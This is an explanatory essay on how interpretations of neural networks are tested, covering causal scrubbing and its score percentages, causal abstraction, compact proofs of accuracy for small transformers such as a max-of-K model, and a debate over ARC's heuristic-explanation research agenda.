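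### Induction heads

The harder test was a two-layer, attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads, which help the model continue a pattern it has seen before. For example, suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name appears early in a text, a later "Durs" should lead the model to predict "ley".

In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token onto the next one, so that "ley" carries a record of the preceding "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head attends to the earlier "ley", which carries that record, and copies it to the output. An attention head compares the current token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector to determine where to attend, then copies the value vector from there. On this account, the induction head's queries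 and values come directly from the tokens, and its keys come only from the first-layer head.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) reports experiments on web text, limited to positions where the last token is one for which induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160. Running the two induction heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213, so the heads accounted for a difference of 0.053. Each experiment measured how much of that difference a hypothesis recovered.

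When each claim was tested alone, the one about values recovered 90%, the one about keys 79%, and the one about queries 51%. Testing all three together recovered only 35%, with a loss of about 0.194. This is a good argument for making every swap at once, since a reader who saw only the separate results could easily think the account is mostly right.

The team then revised the account step by step, using the score as a guide:

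- Other first-layer heads also send the induction heads information about the current and previous tokens. Including their average effect raised the score to 62%.
- The induction heads sometimes match several tokens in a row, such as "D" and "urs" together. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%.
- Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving these heads and the head that looks one token back unscrubbed raised the score to 91%, but only by making the hypothesis less specific.
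- The team then restored some of that specificity by treating the copy-seeking heads as if they always attended to the current token itself. Copies of a token look alike to a first-layer head, so this should make little difference. The score was 86%.

A further refinement, for places such as quotation marks where the head that looks one token back behaves unusually, brought the score to 89%.

Redwood thinks reaching an account this precise would have been significantly harder with ad hoc tests. But the low first result did not surprise the specialists much. Some of the researchers who had published the standard account guessed roughly the right figure when Redwood described the experiment to them.

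The 86% supports a claim about which paths carry the information, and this is a narrower claim than the word "explanation" suggests. In these experiments, the interpretation graph was the model's own graph with certain edges removed, and its nodes had no human-readable meaning. The team says its final hypotheses are neither fully specific nor fully understandable.

### What the percentages measure

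The percentages compare three losses:

recovered = 100% × (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

A score of 100% means that the scrubbed model does as well as the original, and 0% means that it does no better than the baseline. Scores can be negative or exceed 100%. The authors call the percentage an arithmetic aid and say it is not very meaningful as a fraction.

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on the baseline. For the induction heads, the baseline was the model's loss with those two heads running on another text. For the parenthesis checker, it was the loss after shuffling the network's answers among the inputs, which was 4.30 against an original loss of 0.0003. This baseline is very high because the network is extremely confident, and a confident answer assigned to the wrong input produces a large loss. The full account of the parenthesis checker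 had a scrubbed loss of 1.22, and (4.30 − 1.22)/4.30 gives the reported 72%.

A program that ignored the string altogether would have done better. In the dataset, 26% of strings are balanced, so a constant forecast of 26% has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573.

With this as the baseline, the full account would score about −113%, and even the broadest claim, with a loss of 0.30, would drop from 93% to about 48%. Members of the team later said they should probably have published the comparison. They still thought the result was meaningful, because scrubbing keeps the network's confidence while breaking some of the connections that justify it. The accuracy figures give this view some support, since the scrubbed network classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

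Some months after publication, Shlegeris commented under *Causal Scrubbing* that such experiments on the two networks give "numbers like 20% and 50%". These are well below most of the published results, and he didn't say which hypotheses or baselines he meant. The choice of data could explain part of the gap, since the induction scores fall when the team counts every token instead of only the selected ones. The baseline could also explain part of it, as the 48% above shows, but his comment doesn't confirm either explanation.

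He also wrote that he no longer knew how to interpret the numbers. A score of 95% would have inclined him to think an explanation was basically correct. At the scores he quoted, he found it plausible that the explanations were good enough for alignment, but also that they were useless. He proposed keeping the score as a target when searching for explanations, but judging the results by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

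A hypothesis can also score highly by claiming very little. Under the hypothesis that everything in the network matters, no replacement changes anything relevant, and the score is 100%. One has to consider the score together with the hypothesis's specificity, which causal scrubbing doesn't measure. ARC's surprise accounting adds a penalty for the explanation itself. Redwood's researchers considered a similar idea, a limit on how far a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swaps, but didn't work it out.

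### Claims the test can't settle

Suppose a component detects feature A, and a researcher says it detects feature B. If A and B always occur together in the dataset, both descriptions permit the same swaps and get the same score. If they are highly correlated, the wrong description scores only slightly lower. For example, an earlier account of the parenthesis checker left out the check that the string starts with "(" and still scored 88%. The team could not tell from that score alone that a check was missing. Adding it raised the score to 93%.

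The swaps also require exact agreement. If a component represents a continuous quantity, such as the proportion of opening parentheses, the algorithm won't exchange an input with a proportion of 0.50 for one with 0.51. Redwood considers this strictness inconsistent, since researchers accept hypotheses that recover only part of the model's performance. The team experimented with a generalized version in which a hypothesis assigns different probabilities to different swaps. This version would also let researchers search for hypotheses by gradient descent, but the team hadn't settled basic questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses into one.

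For some hypotheses, the dataset contains no suitable replacement for an input. Redwood's example is text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one such text exists on the web, so the algorithm could replace it only with itself, and the experiment would test nothing. Researchers could avoid this problem by generating suitable inputs instead of looking for them in the dataset.

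The algorithm can also be slow. It visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. An interpretation with ten layers of three nodes, where every node is connected to all three in the next layer, would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths through it. Redwood knew of this problem and had tried several times to fix it.

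The most serious limit of causal scrubbing is that a false hypothesis can pass. Networks sometimes contain circuits that suppress a useful shortcut because it doesn't always apply. On a dataset where the shortcut does apply, suppressing it only hurts performance. A researcher who leaves the suppressing circuit out of the hypothesis will overestimate how much the shortcut contributes, and that overestimate can hide the hypothesis's omission of another helpful component. Breaking a correlation between two sources of error can also make a scrubbed network look better than it should.

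One reader proposed comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input instead of comparing average losses. Suppose a network computes sin(*x*) on data where every correct answer is 0. A scrubbed network that computed cos(*x*) would have the same average squared error over a full cycle, so it would recover 100% of the performance while computing a different function. The reply, in the discussion under the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, was that comparing outputs would catch this case but not every false hypothesis. A network might compute sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*) with three separate components. A hypothesis that mentions only the first would reproduce every output exactly but omit the other two. Comparing outputs would also require researchers to explain the noise in a network's answers, which they may not care about.

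Another suggestion was to include swaps that should change the behavior and check that they do. Redwood objected that such swaps may push the network far from anything it encounters in normal operation, so a correct account of how it normally works could fail the test.

### An adversary that adds what is missing

Redwood's researchers had hoped for something like a proof checker, which never accepts an invalid proof. They came to think that no efficient algorithm can reject every false interpretation, and they guess that the problem is NP-hard, which would mean it has no known fast solution. They proposed a weaker standard and credit ARC with most of the ideas.

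An adversary receives the hypothesis and looks for the added details that would change the predicted performance most. If it points out the suppressing circuit, for instance, the scrubbed network has to preserve the relation between that circuit and the input, and the exaggerated score falls. A hypothesis passes if no addition makes much difference. The adversary therefore has to find any missing mechanisms, much as a heuristic estimate stands until somebody supplies another argument.

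The scheme needs a way to join the two sides' hypotheses. This is simple when both concern the same graph. The joint hypothesis then permits a swap only if both original hypotheses permit it. But the adversary, like the original researcher, may rewrite the graph, and the two rewritten graphs can have incompatible shapes. In an earlier draft of the work, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this freedom to rewrite the graph one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems. They can't simply forbid rewriting, since they relied on it to express their claims about both networks. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

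The problem also matters when nobody reads the explanation. Much of Redwood's interest in the method came from such uses, including ARC's strategies for eliciting latent knowledge. Another idea was to compare a weak model that people trust with a strong one that they don't, and to look for differences in the explanations of why both take similar actions. A search over millions of candidate explanations would probably find any false one that scores well, so these uses need a check that holds up under heavy optimization, which causal scrubbing doesn't provide without the adversary.

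### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing is closely related to causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford developed. Causal abstraction also represents an interpretation as a graph and tests it by swapping activations. In its basic experiment, called an interchange intervention, researchers make the same swap in the network and in the interpretation, then check whether the two outputs agree.

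In the toy network, an interchange intervention could run the input (1, 6, 2), where only the second number exceeds 3, while giving B the activation it has on (8, 0, 4). Under the interpretation, this changes both B and D from "yes" to "no", and the intervention tests whether the network's answer changes in the same way. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap while holding D's answer at "yes", because it makes only replacements that should preserve the behavior. It compares the network's performance with and without scrubbing, not the network's output with the interpretation's.

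Unlike causal abstraction, causal scrubbing also unfolds the network into a tree, so different paths can carry different inputs. The same component can therefore have several activations in a single scrubbed run. A researcher developing a third method of this kind at first saw the two as different implementations of the same idea, but later concluded that their kinds of intervention differ more than he had thought.

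Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing*, show that causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and Jenner's own framework each accept some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. It is less clear how often the methods disagree about hypotheses that researchers actually propose. If they often do, whether a hypothesis counts as "faithful" depends partly on the choice of test. Researchers have since extended the theory of causal abstraction to cover causal scrubbing and several other ways of swapping or removing activations, which at least makes it easier to state where the methods differ.

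### Later use

Other researchers have used causal scrubbing mostly on very small networks. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, one reports that he wrote his own version to check the published account of modular addition, and that the account held up quite well. Two others used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of interpretability puzzles set by Stephen Casper, in which contestants had to work out what a small network computes.

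Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, an algorithm for automatic circuit discovery, according to one of ACDC's developers. ACDC starts from a dataset and a measure of behavior and removes connections that seem not to matter. The developer wrote that the two methods usually belong to different stages of a project, since ACDC helps form a hypothesis and causal scrubbing tests it. He considered both somewhat inefficient, ACDC because a network has so many connections and causal scrubbing because an interpretation has so many paths.

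At Redwood, Variengien tried the method on a circuit he had helped find in the language model GPT-2. The circuit identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something, so that the model can end the sentence with the right name. In his first experiment, he left all the layers of neurons intact and scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit, using sentences with the same template but different names. Leaving those layers intact made the test lenient, because the published account of the circuit had not explained what they contribute. Shlegeris later called Redwood's results on this circuit mediocre, and the team stopped working on interpretability within months of publishing the method.

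## The case for short proofs as a measure of understanding

A false interpretation can pass causal scrubbing if its errors happen to offset each other. A proof has to allow for the worst case, so it can't rely on errors cancelling by luck. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this strictness to grade interpretations. They turned an account of how a small transformer works into proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy, then compared the proofs by length and by how close each bound was to the true accuracy.

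Jason Gross, who led the project, had previously worked on verifying the encryption code behind secure web connections. In March 2025 he told the interviewer Daniel Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that he had first wanted proofs about networks for their own sake. The proofs were very hard to get, and the project gradually became a way to measure how good an interpretation is.

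### Turning an interpretation into a theorem

The theorems all have the form

average score of the network ≥ *b*,

where the score in these experiments is accuracy on uniformly random inputs. Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads the network's weights and outputs *b*. The other is a mathematical argument, written once on paper, that the program's output never exceeds the true accuracy of any network with this architecture. The argument is short and doesn't change from one network to the next, so the length of a proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes to run. The time people spend studying the network in order to write the program doesn't count.

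Two proofs about a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. The first shows that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work. The second runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy. An intermediate proof runs the network on some inputs and assumes that it fails on the rest. If the network is perfect, running it on half the inputs proves that accuracy is at least 50%. An interpretation is worth something if it gives a better bound than these proofs for the same amount of work.

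The interpretation supplies a simplified version of the network. The program calculates how well this version performs, then bounds how much the omitted parts could change the result. Gross and colleagues call this second step a pessimal ablation. It assigns each unexplained component the value that lowers performance most, rather than a resampled activation.

The proofs are about real numbers, but computers round their results. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this one gap, which they left to future work and expect existing verification methods to handle.

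### A transformer that finds the largest number

The task, max-of-*K*, is to output the largest of *K* whole numbers from 0 to 63. Most of the experiments use *K* = 4, the longest input for which the team could feasibly run the brute-force proof. The transformer has one attention layer with a single head, and no layers of neurons. The team trained 151 copies from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

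All the copies work in much the same way. From the last position, the head attends to every number in the sequence, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. On the sequence 10, 42, 40, 17, the number 42 gets about 92% of the attention, so the output is 42. Sequences are harder when the second-largest number is closer to the largest. If the 40 were a 41, the 42's share would fall to about 77%.

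The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through the head. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

The evidence for the attention pattern comes from a 64 × 64 table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. The table is almost rank one, meaning every row is nearly a multiple of the same row. Its largest singular value, which measures the strength of that shared pattern, is about 620 times the second largest. Zeroing the part of the attention that depends on position left average accuracy at 99.93%, so by the usual ablation standard that part does nothing, but a proof still has to bound its effect.

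### Brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. It takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. Each additional number in the input multiplies the count of sequences by 64.

The cubic proof is named for the computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on the fact that, in attention, a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them repeated. Instead of checking the sequence 5, 50, 20, 30, for example, the proof checks simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers. These keep the largest number, 50, and the last, 30, but repeat one of the others, as in 5, 50, 5, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it must be right on the original. Many originals share the same simpler sequences,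 so the proof needs far fewer checks. The program also assumes the least favorable order of the numbers instead of trying every order.

This proof requires little knowledge of the mechanism. Gross told Filan that it uses only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and treats everything else as error. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Running the network on individual sequences with the same amount of computation would guarantee about 0.00002%.

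A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of largest number, last number and distractor, so it has to use the fact that attention grows with size. Numbers far enough below the largest get little attention, so the program groups them and assumes that the head copies whichever would do the most harm. If a distractor is too close to the largest number, the program counts the sequence as an error, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy considerably. If it required a gap of at least 3 everywhere, it would count about 12% of all sequences as errors before examining the network, since only (62/64)⁴ ≈ 88% have such a gap. The actual program chooses the gap separately for different cases. Its basic version takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2% accuracy.

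The way a proof combines worst cases also strongly affects its bound. Suppose one part of a network contributes *y* to a score and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that minimizes each part separately shows only that the total is at least −10, because it in effect sets *y* to 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the average effect of a shared variable into one term before taking minimums. Without this step, the basic sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

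Other versions use the fact that rows in the attention table nearly repeat. One guarantees 67.5%. Another avoids multiplying together the matrices that make up the table, which would save work in a larger network, but it guarantees only 31.6%.

The reduction in computation is much greater for longer inputs. The team tested its strategies on 604 additional networks with longer inputs, including some with a larger vocabulary. With *K* = 20, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average. This shows that knowledge of a mechanism can replace an infeasible check of every input, at least for a task where a single token determines the answer.

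### Relating length and tightness to understanding

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. To measure how much understanding each one uses, they counted its unexplained dimensions, the numbers that have to be looked up because the interpretation doesn't determine them. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary table that assigns 64 scores to each of 64⁴ inputs, which makes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ dimensions. The cubic proof splits the network into five smaller tables with about 2¹⁴ dimensions in total.

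These are the averages over the 151 networks with *K* = 4, with operations and dimensions rounded to powers of 2:

| Proof | Main fact about the mechanism | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | One token determines the answer | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Basic sub-cubic | Larger numbers get more attention | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
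| Low-rank attention | Rows of the attention table nearly repeat | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Attention matrices kept separate | Rows of the attention table nearly repeat | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |

Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive. It follows partly from the definition of an unexplained dimension, which is something the proof has to check by enumeration.

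A better test compares proofs of the same length. Some proof strategies replace the attention table with its rank-one approximation, which is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. The bounds were tighter where the approximation was more accurate. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the approximation accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound (22% for *K* = 20). So a more faithful interpretation gives a better guarantee, though other factors evidently matter too.

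Pooling all the strategies reverses the relationship, so that more understanding goes with worse bounds. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. A more detailed interpretation discards more of the network, and unless it is perfect, some of what it discards affects the answer. The parenthesis checker's causal scrubbing scores fell for a similar reason. Here, though, the length of the proof measures how specific the interpretation is. The method still provides no way to weigh length against bound, so it doesn't determine whether 95.3% for 2²⁵ operations reflects a better explanation than 70.2% for 2²¹. Surprise accounting would at least measure both in bits.

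Gross and colleagues also looked at individual proofs. They couldn't much shorten the part about copying, and they didn't understand how the network's small matrices implement copying. But they could replace every row of the direct path's table with the average row and hardly affect the bound, which shows that the direct path depends little on the last number. They acknowledge, though, that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

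A short proof can also leave out facts people would want to know. The attention scores rise almost linearly with the size of the number, which neatly describes what the network learned. No proof uses this linearity, so nothing would lead an automated search for short proofs to find it.

### Structureless noise

The worst obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small interactions inside the network that follow no known pattern. The attention table is a product of four matrices. Removing the main patterns from each leaves matrices that look random. In the network the team studied most closely, the product of these leftovers changes the attention scores within a row by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 in the same units, so the leftovers are harmless.

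The difficulty is to prove this without multiplying out the matrices. Cheaper methods have to assume the worst about how the leftovers combine, and the bound on that 1.85 depends enormously on the method:

- Multiplying the largest singular values of the four matrices gives a bound of about 43.
- Using the Frobenius norm, a cruder measure of a matrix's size that is quick to compute, gives 2,732.
- A method designed for this problem, which tracks the largest difference within each row, gives 5.67 if the proof can afford to multiply some of the matrices.
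- The same method gives 97 if the proof multiplies none of them.

With a bound of 97, the proof can't rule out that noise cancels out a difference of 13 between two numbers, and with a bound of 2,732, that it outweighs the whole range from 0 to 63. In this network, switching from the third method to the fourth lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

A rough calculation shows why the bounds grow so fast. Each entry in a product of two of these matrices can be a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have similar sizes and random signs, the sum is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 times as large as one term. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the sum is 32 times as large. The worst-case figure is therefore about 5.7 times too high, and this excess compounds with each multiplication, reaching a factor of about 180 after three. A deep network has many more steps, so the provable bound becomes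 useless even if the noise stays small in practice.

For a single layer without neurons, one can multiply out the matrices, at some loss of speed. Gross told Filan that this stops working once there are nonlinear functions between the matrices. The proof then has to consider all the ways the nonlinearities might interact, which can amount to running the network on every input.

### A layer of neurons as numerical integration

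*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to a nonlinear layer in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that the layer receives waves encoding the two inputs and produces waves of twice the frequency. They had checked this by running the layer on every input, which does not explain the layer for the purpose of a compact proof.

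The new account concerns each neuron's phase, or how far its wave is shifted around the circle. Most of the 512 neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency, and the shift in a neuron's output is almost exactly twice the shift in its input. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, a neuron with input shift φ contributes approximately

ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] × cos(*kc* + 2φ),

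where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and *k* is a multiple of 2π/59. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over all the shifts:

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

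The right-hand side is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 59, which is the correct answer. (The real contribution also has a factor that depends on *a* − *b*. It can shrink a frequency's contribution almost to nothing, and the network compensates with additional frequencies.)

This account removes the need to run the layer on all 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs. One only has to bound how badly the rectangles approximate the curve, and calculus gives a bound from the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus 59. Yip and colleagues obtained bounds that they counted as meaningful because the possible error was smaller than the quantity being approximated. They also confirmed that their results hold in another 150 transformers.

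But the bounds are loose, and Gross described them to Filan as "kind of bad". The rectangles overestimate the area in some places and underestimate it in others, and in the real network these errors largely cancel. Nobody has explained why the network's particular shifts make the errors cancel so well, so the proof has to add them up as if they didn't cancel. Gross said this is typical, and that whenever he got stuck trying to shorten a proof, he looked again and found something about the network that he hadn't understood.

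### Comparing rival interpretations

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross used proofs to judge rival interpretations of networks trained on group operations. A group operation combines two elements into a third, just as two shuffles of a deck, done in sequence, amount to a single shuffle. Modular addition is a special case. Two accounts of such a network may use different concepts, which makes them hard to compare directly. But if researchers can turn each account into a proof about the same network, they can compare the proofs' lengths and the bounds they establish.

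According to Gross, the proof in this study has two parts. The first uses a symmetry argument to show that an idealized set of weights always gives the right answer, and by what margin. The second shows that the real weights are close enough to the ideal ones for the margin to cover the difference. Essentially all of the work goes into the error terms in the second part, which Gross finds tedious and not very illuminating.

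The methods for handling error terms in max-of-*K* may at least be reusable, since Gross says they worked exactly the same way for modular addition and group operations. All three are small algorithmic tasks, so this is only weak evidence about language models, but he expects the methods to apply to any architecture built on matrix multiplication.

### Whether proof is too strict

The max-of-*K* results support, on a small scale, ARC's objection that a proof must bound every incidental interaction. The leftovers from four matrices have almost no effect on the network, yet bounding them with the least compute removed more than half of the guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues, whose project ARC funded, suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case, much as ARC does. Researchers have also tried a heuristic estimate on the max-of-*K* model.

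Gross nevertheless defends strictness by comparing the problem to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation must describe the growth processes and show that nothing in the body acts as a poison, even one that kills in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time on the first task. To prove a claim, they must also consider the second, because any mechanism they overlook might break the behavior.

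Another of his examples is a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". Proving this seemingly trivial property would rule out every attack that lets someone run arbitrary code in the browser, because such an attacker could also make it print. Evidence that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule them out. The example shows why someone might want a proof, but it concerns software that people designed. For a trained network, somebody first has to find a property that is both provable and strong enough to matter.

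He also wants a target that an optimizer can't cheat. Language models can already label the neurons of other models, but it is hard to tell how far to trust the labels. If a model produced a proof instead, one could check it and grade it by its length and bound. Causal scrubbing is less suitable because it gives a perfect score to the hypothesis that everything matters. Counting the nodes in the hypothesis doesn't fix this, since a single node could contain the whole network.

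Rewarding short descriptions of what a network computes would not measure understanding either. For a perfect max-of-*K* network, "it computes the maximum" is very short but reveals nothing about how. A compact proof has to establish that these particular weights compute the maximum, with less work than running the network on every input.

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi use explanatory virtues, qualities that make one explanation better than another, to assess methods of evaluating interpretations. They rate compact proofs favorably on many of these virtues. The method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, precise explanations give tighter bounds, and a meaningful bound generally requires an explanation in terms of causes and mechanisms. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs himself, so this is not an independent assessment. "Simplicity" here also means that the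 proof is quick to check, and a person might learn little from reading it. When Filan raised this worry, Gross replied that a sufficiently compact proof would at least show that an explanation exists, and the remaining problem would be to translate it for people.

Gross considers current interpretability "horrible" by the standard of compact proofs, since it beats brute force by only a little, but he thinks it is going decently well if the aim is to discover meaningful structure. He doesn't expect proofs about large language models as companies now deploy them, apart from proofs that mostly run the model and merge a few nearly identical cases. He sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs if developers are willing to retrain a model to suppress its noise and match a partial interpretation. For most high-stakes uses, he would rather have a model write ordinary software and then prove things about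 the software.

Gross's plan for language models in early 2025 was to use the method as a guide even where the proofs fail. The project started from crosscoders, which are small networks trained to describe the activations of all of a model's layers at once as combinations of a few active features. If features didn't interact, one could run each feature through the model separately instead of running every input. A proof would have to bound the interactions, which would take roughly as much computation as running the model once for each pair of features. Gross thought the guarantees would almost certainly be vacuous, and he conceded that the method might not even save any work over brute force. But the size of each error term would show which features interact most, and so where the interpretation is incomplete.

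This use assumes that a large error term points to something researchers have yet to understand. Gross's experience with modular addition supports the assumption, but structureless noise is a reason to doubt it. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why noise fails to build up across layers. In those cases, the bound would be loose because a proof was required, and further interpretation would not tighten it. Researchers can't tell from a proof's length and tightness whether its bound is loose because of such noise or because they have yet to understand something.

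Gross suggests that one could prove things about the structured parts of a network and use heuristic or sampling-based estimates for the rest, though he says this is his own view of heuristic arguments and not ARC's. For example, one might compute a random sample of the entries in the leftover attention table and, if those are small, infer that the others probably are too. He hadn't worked out the details. Different paths through a network share some matrices, so it isn't obvious when one can treat the estimates for those paths as independent.

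## The case for interpretability without a general theory of explanation

Gross would prove things about the structured parts of a network and estimate the rest, but someone has to decide which parts to treat as noise. ARC hopes to settle such questions with a general theory of explanation. Researchers could instead settle them separately for each network, using whatever mathematics suits it. They could also stop seeking complete explanations and judge their methods by practical results.

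### Independence as one ingredient

In the discussion under ARC's 2024 overview of its research, a mathematician argued in detail for working from particular networks. A diagram in the overview places heuristic explanations at the root of ARC's plan. ARC hopes to use them to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic outputs and to notice when a model produces an answer by an unusual mechanism. Both would help keep AI systems trying to do what their operators want.

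The critic liked much of the diagram but not its root. Heuristic arguments offer a way to treat one part of a system as noise, or to treat two parts as being as independent as one's observations allow, and the critic thought this was worth studying. But ARC also needs a principled way to decide which of two interpretations is more correct, and a way to flag a network that is behaving unusually. The critic saw no strong evidence that a better understanding of independence would provide either.

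The critic compared ARC's position to that of Stephen Wolfram, who believes ideas about cellular automata (systems like the Game of Life) can describe all of physics. One can find cellular automata interesting, and even useful to physicists, without accepting that a theory of everything should start from them.

The critic used the texture of a cat's fur to show what was missing. An image network that recognizes or generates fur has to deal with a lot of randomness, so some of its components should count as independent. Not every pixel can be independent, because the picture would then look like TV static. According to the critic, nobody working on heuristic arguments had yet guessed which components these were, and the field needed ideas at this level of detail to have enough contact with experiment.

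The critic also questions the step from proofs to heuristic explanations, and thinks the natural way to relax a proof like Gross's is ordinary interpretability. For the max-of-*K* transformer, this could mean keeping the finding that larger numbers get more attention and checking by experiment that the leftover interactions are harmless.

In the critic's view, surprise accounting could score an explanation once somebody has an interpretation and good independence assumptions, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. ARC's example illustrates this, since the designer of the Boolean circuit already knew that its bottom half negated the top half.

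Causality offers a precedent. Some early work suggested that formal tests of causal claims would give interpretability better foundations. The critic observes that researchers now use these tests productively, but as one part of an analysis.

### Starting from real systems

These objections rest on a view of how mathematics becomes useful, modeled on the physics of systems with very many interacting parts. Physicists noticed that certain systems behave the same way at large scales, a phenomenon they call universality. Lev Landau and others then worked out that, for a special but large class of systems, they could predict this behavior after averaging away the fine detail. Their work led to renormalization, a set of methods for describing a system at successively larger scales. The critic doubts that physicists would have got this far by trying to analyze magnet-like systems in full generality.

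Trained neural networks probably have particular structure because they learn from a world that is itself structured. For example, they might have many approximate symmetries, or separate mechanisms for small-scale and large-scale patterns. A theory that covers every possible network can't use that structure.

ARC avoids safety methods that rely on properties of current networks, because it assumes the worst when an algorithm's success depends on unknown facts about future AI systems. Further training might remove such a property, perhaps because networks without it perform better or escape detection.

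The critic replies that some assumptions break more easily than others. The slightest change breaks an assumption that some parameter is exactly 0, but an assumption that one effect is much weaker than another still holds after any sufficiently small change. Breaking the second kind would take something like a new architecture, which researchers would notice. A theory could therefore be robust without covering every conceivable network.

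This answers part of ARC's worry, but somebody still has to find an assumption that is this durable and also strong enough to be useful for safety, and the critic offered only candidates. The critic also conceded that some mathematicians, such as Andrew Wiles and Grigori Perelman, succeeded by the more direct route, so ARC's bet isn't necessarily bad.

### What Hilton was willing to defend

Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began, and he didn't claim to rebut it fully. He distinguished four versions of ARC's position, from the least specific to the most:

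1. Explanations should be primarily mathematical rather than "story-centric", or built around an account in words. Hilton was comfortable defending this.
2. They should also agree with ARC's intuitions about information, along the lines of surprise accounting. He considered this quite promising.
3. They should be loosely based on independence assumptions. He called this a reasonable best guess that ARC shouldn't be too attached to.
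4. They should satisfy specific formal requirements, such as the proposal that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. He thought this was probably too specific, and that ARC had focused on it too much.

This gives up much of what the critic attacked, since the main complaint was about making independence the foundation. Hilton mostly defended using mathematics instead of stories.

One of Hilton's reasons is that AI systems may have concepts that people have no words for, in which case a story told in human concepts would leave something out, however carefully written. He is sure that this rules out relying on stories alone in the worst case, and he thinks it may already be a problem with current models. A mathematical explanation could refer to a direction in the network's activations without naming what it represents.

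He also doesn't accept that complicated systems can only be analyzed in ad hoc ways. By the same reasoning, a simple algorithm like gradient descent couldn't have produced anything as complex as a modern network. Like Christiano, he thinks a program might find explanations step by step, the way training builds networks. He notes that this argument doesn't apply to brains. The analogy makes an automatic search more plausible, but it is weak evidence that the search would succeed, because a procedure that builds networks well may not explain them well.

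Hilton's other reasons concern how the field should divide its effort. He considers empirical work more promising overall than ARC's theoretical approach. But far more people already do empirical work, and their methods could all fail together if they depend on the same facts about current models. Theoretical work offers a partial fallback if that happens. He also doesn't see how one would analyze stories theoretically.

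Hilton added that mechanistic interpretability had so far done very little to beat simpler baseline methods on downstream tasks, which are practical tasks such as detecting a hidden flaw. He therefore regarded interpretability as largely unproven, but he said the same of every alignment approach not already in use at AI companies, including ARC's.

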